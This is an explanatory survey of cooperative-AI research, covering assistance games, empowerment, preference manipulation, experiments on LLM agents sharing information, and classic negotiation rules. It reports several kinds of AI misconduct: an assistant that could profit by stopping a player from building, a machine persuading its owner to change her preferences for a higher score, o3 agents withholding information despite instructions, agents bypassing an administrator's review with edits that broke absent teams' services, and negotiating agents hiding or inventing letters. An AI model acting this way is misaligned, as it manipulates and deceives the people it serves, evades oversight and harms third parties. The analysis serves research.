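### AssistanceZero and the problem of scale

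Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan while uncertain about the person's goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation exponentially easier by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. But games in later studies still had fewer than 20 possible goals.

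*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. An assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the player can see the plan. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake. The assistant can help dig a foundation with little knowledge of the plan, but it needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

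PPO, a standard learning algorithm, did badly. Early in training most of its guesses lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and the program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert. They tested both with a simulated player on houses that had not appeared in training.

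| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates a human expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also built the same house repeatedly under different conditions. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Players were impressed that AssistanceZero removed similar blocks after they broke one or two misplaced ones.

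In one of their failed attempts to improve PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that dropping the shared payoff in this way could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The results are good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals. But a computer can check every block of a house against a complete plan, and most requests to a chatbot don't come with one. Laidlaw and colleagues propose, as future work, a version for language models in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to deceive the user because the judge would be given the real task.

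Timing is another difficulty. *MindZero* (2026) describes a helper that must infer a person's goal early enough to be useful but not so early that it works towards the wrong one, which can be worse than waiting.

There is also a limit to what any fast algorithm can guarantee. With ten possible goals and ten actions for each player, there are already 10^20 pairs of strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is a worst-case limit, so pairs may do much better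 in practice. The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm, which real users won't do.

### Helping without inferring a goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem of inferring a person's goals. It proposes training assistants to increase "human empowerment", meaning a person's ability to control their environment.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares empowering a person to good parenting, which enables a child to make important decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome. It measures empowerment by mutual information, which here means how much an observer can learn from a person's action about what happens later. For example, suppose a person in a hall with four doors to four different rooms is equally likely to choose any of them. If all the doors are locked, she stays in the hall whatever she chooses, and the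 mutual information is 0 bits. If all are open, her choice determines where she ends up, and the mutual information is 2 bits. A robot can therefore empower her by unlocking the doors, without knowing which room she wants.

The same work proves that, under certain assumptions, greater empowerment guarantees a person a higher minimum reward on average. Two of these assumptions are that her possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world and that she could eventually reach any state. Real goals are not spread evenly. If she almost always wanted to go to the kitchen, a robot that knew this would open the kitchen door first.

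Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming assistants, which often write a long block of code that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. Their method picks a point in each of a set of human-written programs and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code is. It trains the assistant to write the predictable stretch and then stop, which leaves the decisions to the programmer.

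In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The study was small, but its results are encouraging and suggest that an assistant can be more helpful by doing less, which a count of completed tasks would not show. The method should help least when a programmer wants something unusual, because the predictable continuation is then more likely to be wrong.

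### Altruistic regret: helping when the helper has interests too

In the games above, the machine has nothing to lose except the person's reward. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, give each side its own private payoffs but still score the AI by how its partner does. Their measure is the altruistic regret of Loftin and colleagues, which over T rounds is

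R = Σ (v* − v_t),

where v_t is what the partner gets in round t and v* is its payoff in its worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

Suppose A and B play ten rounds of the contract game, where B's benchmark is 3 per round. If they never agree, B gets 2 each round and A's altruistic regret is 10. If they carry out the full swap every round, B gets 5 each time and A's regret is −20, which is negative because B does better than the benchmark. In an assistance game with B as the person, the standard would be far higher. It would be the most A could do for B, which is 10 per round, so the full swap would fall short by 50 over the ten rounds.

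A's own payoff does not appear in the sum, but it affects the benchmark. Because "A serves B" is not an equilibrium, the benchmark for B's payoff is less than 10. To keep altruistic regret low, A has to help B up to a point that depends on A's interests as well as B's.

Çelikok and colleagues imagine a team leader, Alice, who spends weeks teaching an AI assistant to be considerate, but it keeps sending terse messages under pressure and assigning work unfairly. Her colleagues stop telling it about their personal constraints, and it fails to ask. Alice eventually gives up on it. An AI trained only on conversations between people may never have seen people withdraw like this.

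Their solution is the strategy Loftin and colleagues described, in which the AI imitates first and then commits. The proof assumes that the people the AI learns from adapt to whoever they work with and already cooperate well with one another. If they didn't adapt, a partner might punish a single slip for the rest of the game. The AI would then have to imitate people perfectly, and the data it needed would grow exponentially with the length of the game. The results are theorems about simple repeated games, so we don't know whether they would have saved Alice's assistant.

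### Preferences that the machine can change

CIRL treats the person's goal as fixed, but a machine that talks to people can change what they want. Suppose the archive's owner wants a catalogue written by hand. The best one the machine can write is worth 4 to her, and a quick scan is worth 2. The machine could persuade her that scans are what matter, so that she comes to value one at 9. If the machine's score depends on what she wants at the end, it scores 5 more by persuading her and making a scan than by writing the catalogue.

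Scoring the machine by her original preferences would remove this incentive. But the machine would have to keep writing the catalogue even if she thought it over and decided, for good reasons, that a scan would do.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what such a machine should aim for. All of them either lead to unwanted influence or make the machine too cautious. Changing how far ahead the machine plans may partly help. For example, a machine that counts only immediate results has little to gain from slowly persuading someone, though it is less useful for long projects.

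Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. They prove that learning is fundamentally limited when an adversary can choose each new preference in response to earlier rounds. Their algorithms can therefore follow a person whose tastes drift, but they are not guaranteed to work if the machine is shaping those tastes.

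A machine that refused to affect someone's goals would be a poor assistant. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recommends that assistance respond to what emerges during the work, and treats the interaction as a source of evidence people can use to reconsider their goals. But the same interaction also lets a machine steer people. This is the strongest objection to assistance games, because even if the machine infers goals more accurately, someone still has to decide which changes of mind are legitimate.

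### What a person wants and what is good for them

A robot that infers goals from behaviour will make more coffee for someone who drinks it every morning, even if she is trying to give it up. Defenders of assistance games can reply that behaviour is only evidence about the goal. Malik and colleagues' method does not require the person to be rational, so a robot using it could treat some of her coffees as mistakes.

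But the robot then needs a model of how people make mistakes, and a wrong one can mislead it badly. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models that assumed near-optimal play predicted real players poorly. One such model had built 79% of a house after three minutes, while people had built 25%. They got better results by combining planning with imitation of recorded players. Recordings can show how people usually place blocks, but not whether someone who drinks coffee in the morning is making a mistake or doing what they enjoy.

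Another reply is empowerment, which leaves the decision to the person. But this approach also assumes something about what is good for people, namely having more control. For example, someone who asks a robot to lock away the alcohol wants fewer options tomorrow, and a robot that maximised her options would refuse.

Education raises the same problem, since a student may want the answer but learn more without it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants can guide a learner without giving the answer. The simulated user in these tests has asked for guidance, so the assistant can both respect the request and help the student learn. The right response would be harder to determine if a student demanded the answer an hour before a deadline.

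### Several people with conflicting goals

CIRL has one person and one reward function. If an action is worth +10 to one owner and −10 to another, exact information about both values doesn't determine whether the machine should act. Deferring to the owners doesn't solve the problem either, because one would switch the machine off and the other would let it act. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second person to future work.

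The CIRL paper suggests an extension in which a robot maximises the collective utility of people with competing goals. This would keep the mathematics of a single shared payoff, but somebody would have to choose how much each person's utility counts, as with joint welfare. A sole owner gains by teaching the machine her true preferences, but owners who share it may gain by exaggerating theirs, as principals may in delegation games. A later section covers the further problem of owners who also disagree about the facts.

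The same conflict arises with empowerment, because a robot that gives one person control over a shared thermostat takes that control away from everyone else in the room.

### Cooperation or service?

CORE Econ's definition of cooperation requires mutual benefit. A machine with no aims of its own cannot benefit from a common project, so by this definition it serves the person rather than cooperating with her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast AI systems with the human employees that economists study, who have desires of their own. They argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the machine not knowing what its principal wants.

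Still, these games are cooperative in a real sense, because the person and the machine have to adapt to each other. For example, the person makes one paperclip and one staple because she expects the robot to draw the right conclusion about what she wants. She would not have that reason to change her behaviour if she were using a tool. The games also fit Castelfranchi's idea of goal adoption well, since the machine works on her goal only because it is hers.

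Both descriptions are reasonable, but they lead to different expectations. A machine that only serves will never refuse a bad deal, because no deal can be bad for it. This is attractive in an assistant, but it makes the machine a poor model of agents A and B, which each have a project to protect. An assistance game can test whether a machine understands what someone else wants, but not whether an agent with its own work would stop to help.

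## An experiment in which helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether AI agents with their own work will help one another when helping costs them nothing. Ten agents, all running the same language model, work for a fictional company. Between them they hold 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. An agent that has all four can submit the task for $10,000 and then gets a new task.

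A run lasts 20 rounds. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as often as it likes. A public directory shows who holds what. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate with the others to maximise the whole system's revenue.

An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy, so sending doesn't reduce its own earnings. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent between sending and withholding, while an agent that gave any positive weight to the others' earnings would prefer to send.

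The agents also have no strategic reason to withhold pieces. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by defecting. An agent could keep a piece as a bargaining chip, but this would help only if the others refused to send their pieces for free, and they all have the same instruction. Every round spent bargaining also delays tasks that would earn the group money.

Yadav and colleagues estimated the best possible result with a simple program that requests everything it needs, sends whatever others request and submits tasks immediately. Requesting the pieces for a task and submitting it takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should complete about 200 tasks in ten of these two-round periods. The program averaged 204 because copies of the information spread and later tasks needed fewer requests.

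### Unwilling or unable?

A group may fall short of the 204-task ceiling because its agents won't share or because they are bad at requesting pieces and submitting tasks. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to request pieces and submit tasks. The table shows the results for all eight models, which date from 2025, as percentages of that ceiling.

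| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

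OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when it didn't have to answer requests, so it was capable of doing the work. Automating the requests it made didn't help it at all. Gemini-2.5-Flash showed the opposite pattern, since its agents shared readily but were poor at requesting what they needed.

Moderate withholding can greatly reduce the number of completed tasks, because a task needs all four pieces. The o3 agents answered about 60% of requests. If each of four requests had an independent 60% chance of success, all four would succeed 13% of the time.

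When requests were automated, the o3 agents submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they had every piece, compared with all of them when replies were automated. The many automatic requests may have distracted them from their own work. Yadav and colleagues therefore go too far in attributing any shortfall with automated requests to agents withholding, delaying or altering information, since some of it came from agents failing to submit tasks that were ready.

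Distraction could also explain why o3-mini lost two thirds of its output when requests were automated. An unwilling agent should gain little from the automation, but it shouldn't do that much worse. With nothing automated, the o3-mini agents answered 95% of requests. The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling is therefore weak. It is stronger for o3 and GPT-5-mini, which answered only 45%.

The results barely correlated with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a common measure of general ability (r = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found a clear link between ability and collaboration across eleven models. The weakest lost about half of their solo success when working together, and stronger models lost less. That measure combines willingness with skill, so a capable model that withheld information could still be an exception.

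### What the agents wrote

Each agent also had to write "private thoughts" explaining its strategy. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini-2.5-Pro agents planned to build goodwill by answering requests first.

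Only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts contained such phrases, which is another reason to doubt that its agents were deliberately uncooperative. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may rationalise a choice instead of causing it. Still, o3's thoughts fit its behaviour well and suggest that its agents were trying to trade when they had been instructed to help.

The agents may also have misunderstood the rules. The printed instructions refer to "transferring" information and don't state that the sender keeps a copy. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which would be sensible if sending a piece meant giving it away. An attentive agent could have noticed that pieces it had sent were still on its list. But some of the apparent unwillingness to help may have been caution by agents who thought they would lose what they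 sent.

The instructions also included a board showing how much revenue each agent had earned. This could have encouraged agents to compete even though they were told to maximise the total.

### Protocols, bonuses and hidden progress

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes. The first was an explicit protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as possible. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid the revenue board, public system messages and the agents' records of their earlier thoughts. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

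| Model | No change | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, while GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol. Yadav and colleagues take this to mean that bonuses help unwilling models and protocols help incompetent ones. But GPT-5-mini had completed 95% of the possible tasks when replies were automated, so it was hardly incompetent. The protocol also told agents to send what others requested, which may have removed any doubt about whether they should.

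Hiding progress helped several models, perhaps because their agents stopped comparing themselves with others. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on average, although its results varied widely between runs. This change removed three things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered.

### Does a bonus turn help into trade?

With the bonus, an agent can prefer sharing even if it doesn't care about the others, or wants them to do slightly worse. Suppose one more piece would let another agent finish a $10,000 task, and the sender gives that agent's earnings a weight of *w*. Sharing is worth 1,000 + 10,000*w* to the sender, so it shares as long as *w* is above −0.1. An observer who sees it share therefore learns much less about its motives than they would without the bonus.

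Like Castelfranchi's baker, the agent may now help in order to be paid. However, the experimenters pay the bonus and the agent that receives the information gives nothing in return, so any trade is between the sender and the experimenters. *CoopEval* compares ways of sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas. One of the most effective was a contract under which the players trade with each other, making payments that depend on the outcome.

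The effect of the bonus on o3 doesn't show that its agents were selfish, either. An agent that cared only about the group would also have had a new reason to share if it counted the bonuses as part of the system's revenue. With the bonus, the share of requests o3 answered rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from o3 finishing its own work.

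A developer can also reward sharing during training instead of offering incentives for it later. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) did this in a simple environment where a program could calculate how useful each piece of information was. All three trained models scored higher on average across seven collaboration tasks they had not seen. An agent trained this way may share without expecting anything in return, in which case its sharing counts as help, even though rewards produced the habit.

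### Favours outside the workflow

o3 withheld information it had been told to share, but newer models have helped without being told to. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied pairs of agents programming on shared code. Each agent earns points only for its own tasks and can edit only the files its team owns. According to the instructions, an administrator reviews and makes any changes to other files.

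One agent, the requester, always needs a change to a file that belongs to the other agent, the owner. The owner never needs anything in return. After two practice tasks, the administrator stops responding for the remaining ten tasks. The requester is then stuck unless the owner makes the change for it, which Choudhury and colleagues call a favour. The owner is allowed to edit the file, but doing so for the requester bypasses the review.

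To find out whether favours did harm, the researchers included services run by teams that had no agent present. Half of the ten tasks contained a trap, where the most obvious change would break one of these services. In one example, the requester needs larger pages of data, and the owner raises the limit for every service from 100 items to 1,000. The owner could instead add a separate limit for the requester. A favour counted as harmful if an absent team's tests failed and undoing only the favour made them pass again. Every trap had a safe alternative, so all of this harm was avoidable.

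| Model | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours on trap tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 0.0% |

These figures come from runs in which both practice tasks were harmless. When the practice tasks contained traps and the administrator rejected harmful changes, the first three models later did less harm. GPT-6 Luna's share, for example, fell to 25.0%. Across both kinds of run, requesters asked the owner directly for about half of the favours, and owners volunteered the rest after seeing requests meant for the administrator. Owners almost never refused outright. When they didn't help, they usually did nothing or approved the change without making it.

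Choudhury and colleagues then limited the number of turns the owner had for each task, using only GPT-6 Luna. Owners did favours on 86% of tasks with 15 turns, 43% with eight, and none with four, although with four they still completed 98% of their own work. An explicit instruction to help raised the four-turn rate to 87%, so they could have helped within that limit. GPT-6 Luna's agents seem to help others with the turns they expect to have left over.

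Owners also did more favours when they could see the requests. When the researchers told agents to send requests only to the administrator, requesters obeyed, but owners still did favours on 61% of tasks because they could read the requests in a shared channel. Without the channel, the rate fell to 20%. Forbidding agents to make changes that their own tasks didn't need stopped favours completely.

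### When withholding is a failure and when help is

Withholding information was a failure in the ten-agent experiment because the agents had been told to maximise group revenue, they lost nothing by sharing, and nobody outside the group could be hurt. If one of the pieces of information had been a confidential medical record, an agent might have been right to withhold it. Neither study supports defining cooperation simply as helping, which would make all withholding a failure and every favour a success.

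Refusing can also protect people who aren't present. In one run where agents lost points for harming absent teams, an owner noticed that a proposed edit would change numeric codes that other services might rely on. It declined to approve the edit and left the decision to the administrator. A measure that counts only help would rank this agent below one that made the edit and broke another team's service.

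It is harder to say whether a harmless favour is a failure. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *CooperBench* that cooperation may include altruistically helping others with things outside one's own responsibility, and a favour fits that description. Their benchmark gives two agents programming tasks in which their changes may conflict. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. Choudhury and colleagues adapted this benchmark and found favours, which they describe as unintended collaboration, on 70% of tasks.

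Both descriptions are reasonable. The instructions told agents how to request changes to other teams' files, but they didn't forbid owners from changing their own files for a colleague. Many human programmers would do the same if the reviewer had disappeared, and their manager might thank them. The objection to favours is that an owner often cannot tell whether a change is harmless, which is why the workflow includes a review. In a small comparison, agents did no favours when the administrator was available throughout, and requesters' success rate rose from 54% to 93%.

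The owners also couldn't see the absent teams' tests, so the harm is better evidence of carelessness than of indifference. When GPT-6 Luna's agents received reports tracing earlier failures to particular edits, the harmful share of favours on trap tasks fell from 43.9% to 20.7%. They also did favours on more tasks, 87% instead of 77.5%, so they could be both more helpful and less harmful once they knew whom they were affecting.

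### Newer models and mixed groups

Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-agent experiment with newer models. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides the closest evidence, but it tests help that costs the helper. An agent can answer an easy question for a reward, or give up that reward and pay to discover a danger facing its partner. If the agent then warns its partner, the partner can avoid the danger and the team gains.

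In one version, the partner followed a script, and Malenfant varied how much of the team's gain went to the helper. The models understood the payoffs almost perfectly but differed greatly in how often they helped. When helping was good for the team but bad for the helper, Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped in 405 decisions where it would have lost only 0.05 points overall by helping. These differences can't be due to misunderstanding, which supports the distinction between willingness and competence.

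Willingness also depends heavily on the situation. When both agents made their own decisions, Claude Fable 5 looked for the danger 56% of the time if searching was free and 6% of the time if it carried a 0.15-point penalty. A single test is therefore a poor basis for calling a model cooperative or uncooperative.

Some apparent cooperation may be just habit. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could save intermediate results in a store described as for their own convenience, and nobody told them that a partner could read it. GPT-5-nano saved a result in every test, Claude Sonnet 5 in 9 of 50, and Gemini-3.7-Flash in none of 100. An agent's note-taking habits can therefore help a partner it has never heard of, or leave that partner stuck, without the agent intending either.

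The tasks in the ten-agent experiment are also highly artificial. An agent only has to collect four named items and never has to work out what a colleague needs to know. Yadav and colleagues argue that cooperation would be harder in real workplaces, where communication takes time and incentives conflict, so their results probably understate the problem. But the revenue board and the constant swapping of items may have made the exercise look like a trading game, in which agents are rewarded for mutually beneficial exchanges and would be right to bargain.

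All ten agents in each run were copies of one model, so a single flaw in its behavior can affect the whole group. If each copy waits for the others to send something first, none of them sends anything. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found a similar problem when agents chose between two services. With four of the five models tested, almost every agent in a group chose the same service and left capacity on the other unused. A lone o3 agent among nine copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro might have received everything it asked for, and its reluctance to share would have harmed the group much less.

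## Two delivery agents trade errands and disagree about a fair split

Unlike the agents in the ten-agent experiment, agents that work for different owners have no shared total to raise, so each may reasonably ask what it will get in return for helping.

Early work on groups of AI agents largely avoided this question. In the Contract Net, a scheme from 1978, one agent announces a task and others bid to do it, but the scheme gives the bidders no reason to want the work. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth dropped the assumption that artificial agents want to help one another in *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985). Their agents pursue their own goals and cooperate through deals. Two agents each propose a set of deals they would accept, once and simultaneously, and can agree only on a deal that appears in both sets. A follow-up paper, *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents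 in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989), lets the agents make a series of offers instead.

### Which deals the agents would consider

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents are postmen. Each must deliver a bag of letters and cares only about making its round trip as short as possible. Before they set off, they can exchange letters. If A will pass a street anyway, it can deliver B's letter there without travelling any further.

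Suppose A and B are two such agents with vans. Alone, A would drive 12 miles and B would drive 6. They start from different depots, and each has letters for streets near the other's depot, so 10 miles are enough for everything if they cooperate. That saves 8 miles. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume they can divide the 10 miles between them however they like. (In the original problem, both agents start from the same post office and can divide only whole letters.)

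A deal divides all the letters between the two agents. An agent's utility from a deal is the distance it saves compared with delivering its own letters. If A drives 7 miles instead of 12 and B drives 3 instead of 6, A saves 5 miles and B saves 3. If they don't agree, each delivers its own letters and saves nothing.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein keep only the deals that pass two tests. A deal must leave neither agent worse off than working alone, so A can't drive more than 12 miles or B more than 6. It must also be Pareto-optimal, which here means the two drive 10 miles in total. The remaining deals, called the "negotiation set", range from one where A saves 8 miles and B saves nothing to one where B stays at home and saves 6 while A saves 2.

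The model assumes that each agent maximises its expected utility, knows everything relevant and ignores past and future dealings. It also assumes that each agent can check whether the other has delivered the letters it took. This rules out the cheating that ruined the full swap in the prisoner's dilemma, so the agents only have to agree on which deal to make.

### Conceding in turn

In each round of the negotiation, both agents propose a deal from the negotiation set at the same time. After the first round, each agent must either repeat its last proposal or make one that is better for the other agent. They reach agreement when one agent offers the other at least as much as the other asked for. If neither concedes in a round, the talks end without a deal.

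An agent that concedes too readily gets a poor deal, and one that never concedes may get none. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents decide who should move by a method that goes back to the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each agent's willingness to risk conflict is

(what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal) ÷ (what it would lose if the talks failed).

The agent with the lower figure has more to lose from a breakdown, relative to what it is holding out for, and should concede. According to the lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006), it should concede just enough to make the other agent's figure the lower one. The table shows what happens if A and B propose only whole numbers of miles, with A's saving listed first in each proposal.

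| Round | A proposes | B proposes | A's willingness | B's willingness | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 0 | 2, 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | A |
| 2 | 5, 3 | 2, 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
| 3 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | A |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | – | – | Agreement |

In the first round, A would lose 6 of its 8 miles, or 75%, by accepting B's proposal, while B would lose everything by accepting A's. A should therefore stand firm only if it thinks there is less than a 75% chance that B will never give way. Otherwise, the 2 miles B offers are worth more than a gamble on 8.

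The economist John Harsanyi proved that two agents who both use this method always agree on the deal with the largest product of gains. If A and B save a₁ and b₁ under A's proposal, and a₂ and b₂ under B's, then A's willingness is 1 − a₂/a₁ and B's is 1 − b₁/b₂. A's is lower exactly when a₁ × b₁ is less than a₂ × b₂, so the agent whose proposal has the smaller product always concedes. Here the products rise from 0 and 12 to 15 and finally to 4 × 4 = 16, the largest possible for a split of 8 miles.

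The method has a weakness at the last step. Suppose the agents can save only 7 miles, still split in whole numbers, and A proposes 4 for itself and 3 for B, while B proposes the reverse. They are now equally willing to risk getting no deal, so both should concede and then toss a coin between the two proposals, which gives each an expected saving of 3.5 miles. But if A knows that B will concede, A can stand firm and get 4. If both reason this way, neither concedes and they save nothing.

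To address this, Zlotkin and Rosenschein have the agents randomise at this step. In this example, each would concede six times out of seven. Neither could then gain by changing its own strategy, but about one negotiation in 49 would collapse with only a mile at stake.

Endriss describes a much simpler procedure, in which each agent makes one proposal and the proposal with the larger product of gains wins. It leads to the same efficient outcomes and gives neither agent a reason to deviate. He asks why anyone should accept such a procedure. The question applies to the longer method too, because Harsanyi's proof assumes that both agents follow it. An agent that thinks the product of gains is the wrong measure of a fair deal has no reason to adopt a method that always maximises that product.

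### Hiding a letter

Agents that can't see each other's letters must first declare them, and an agent can gain by lying. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, the roads form a loop 8 units long that passes the post office. Agent A has a letter for an address one unit from the post office and another for an address three units away in the opposite direction. Agent B has a letter for the far side of the loop. Alone, each would walk 8 units. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who walks the whole loop with all three letters, so each expects to save 4 units.

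Suppose A hides the nearby letter. A then seems to need only 6 units of walking for its own work, so it would appear to lose by walking the loop. B has to walk 8 units anyway and can pass A's declared address on the way, so the only deal left is for B to carry both declared letters. A then walks 2 units to deliver the hidden one. A saves 6 units instead of 4, B saves nothing, and B can't discover the lie.

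Weighted lotteries remove the advantage in this case. If the agents can set A's chance of walking the loop to any value, the rule equalises their apparent gains by setting it at 3/8. A's expected distance is then 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25, so A saves 3.75 on average, slightly less than it would by being honest.

Flexible deals don't always have this effect. Suppose A, in the 12-mile example, hides a letter that lies on its route and claims it would drive only 10 miles alone. The joint plan still takes 10 miles, so the agents appear to save 6. If they split this saving equally, A drives 7 miles and B drives 3. A actually saves 5 miles, instead of the 4 it would have saved by being honest, and B saves only 3.

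Agents can also invent letters. Endriss imagines two postal workers, Ann and Bob, who both have letters for the same two houses, one near the post office and one further away. Whoever takes the nearer house saves 4 and the other saves 2, so if they toss a coin, each expects to save 3. If Bob falsely claims to have another letter for an address beyond the nearer house, the product rule sends him that way. He stops at the nearer house and saves 4 for certain.

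### Rules for a fair split

Even honest agents may disagree about how to share the 8 miles. Each of the following rules is simple to state and leads to a Pareto-optimal deal.

| Rule | A drives | B drives | A saves | B saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal gains | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 7.43 | 2.57 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Equal driving | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

**The Nash rule** maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point. Its advantage is that the chosen deal doesn't depend on the units in which each agent measures utility. Suppose a mile matters twice as much to B as to A, so B doubles all its numbers. Every product doubles too, so the deal with the largest product is still the one that saves each agent 4 miles.

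**The equal-gains rule**, also known as the egalitarian rule, maximises the smaller of the two gains, which in this example makes them equal. The idea is that two parties who need each other to produce a benefit should benefit equally. But the rule requires a common scale. If B doubles its numbers, A saves 5.33 miles and B saves 2.67, because B's 2.67 miles are now counted as 5.33.

**The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule** divides the gains in proportion to the most each agent could gain. A could save at most 8 miles without making B worse off than working alone, and B could save at most 6, so the rule divides the 8 miles in the ratio 8 to 6. Like the Nash rule, it needs no common scale. Unlike the equal-gains rule, it gives A a larger share because A could have gained more.

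**The equal-driving rule** splits the work instead of the gain. The agents only need to read their odometers, without knowing how far each would have driven alone. In the hidden-letter example above, A would drive 5 miles whether or not it lied. But the rule doesn't account for the disagreement point. If B could have done its own deliveries in 4 miles, driving 5 would leave it worse off than refusing the trade.

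Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare several such rules by the general principles they satisfy. One principle is that removing an option nobody was going to choose should not change the outcome. Suppose B must drive at least 2 miles to keep its battery charged, so it can save at most 4. The Nash and equal-gains rules still save each agent 4 miles. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now divides the saving in the ratio 8 to 4, so B's share falls from 3.43 miles to 2.67, even though every option removed would have saved B more than any of these rules gave it. Defenders of the rule can reply that an equal split would now give B the most it could save, but A only half of the most it could save.

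Another principle is that new opportunities should not make anyone worse off. Suppose a new road, open only to A's van, adds a deal that saves A 9 miles and B 3. Suppose also that the agents may draw lots between deals. The Nash rule now gives B an expected saving of 3.43 miles instead of 4, so the new option leaves B worse off. The equal-gains rule raises each agent's expected saving to 4.8 miles.

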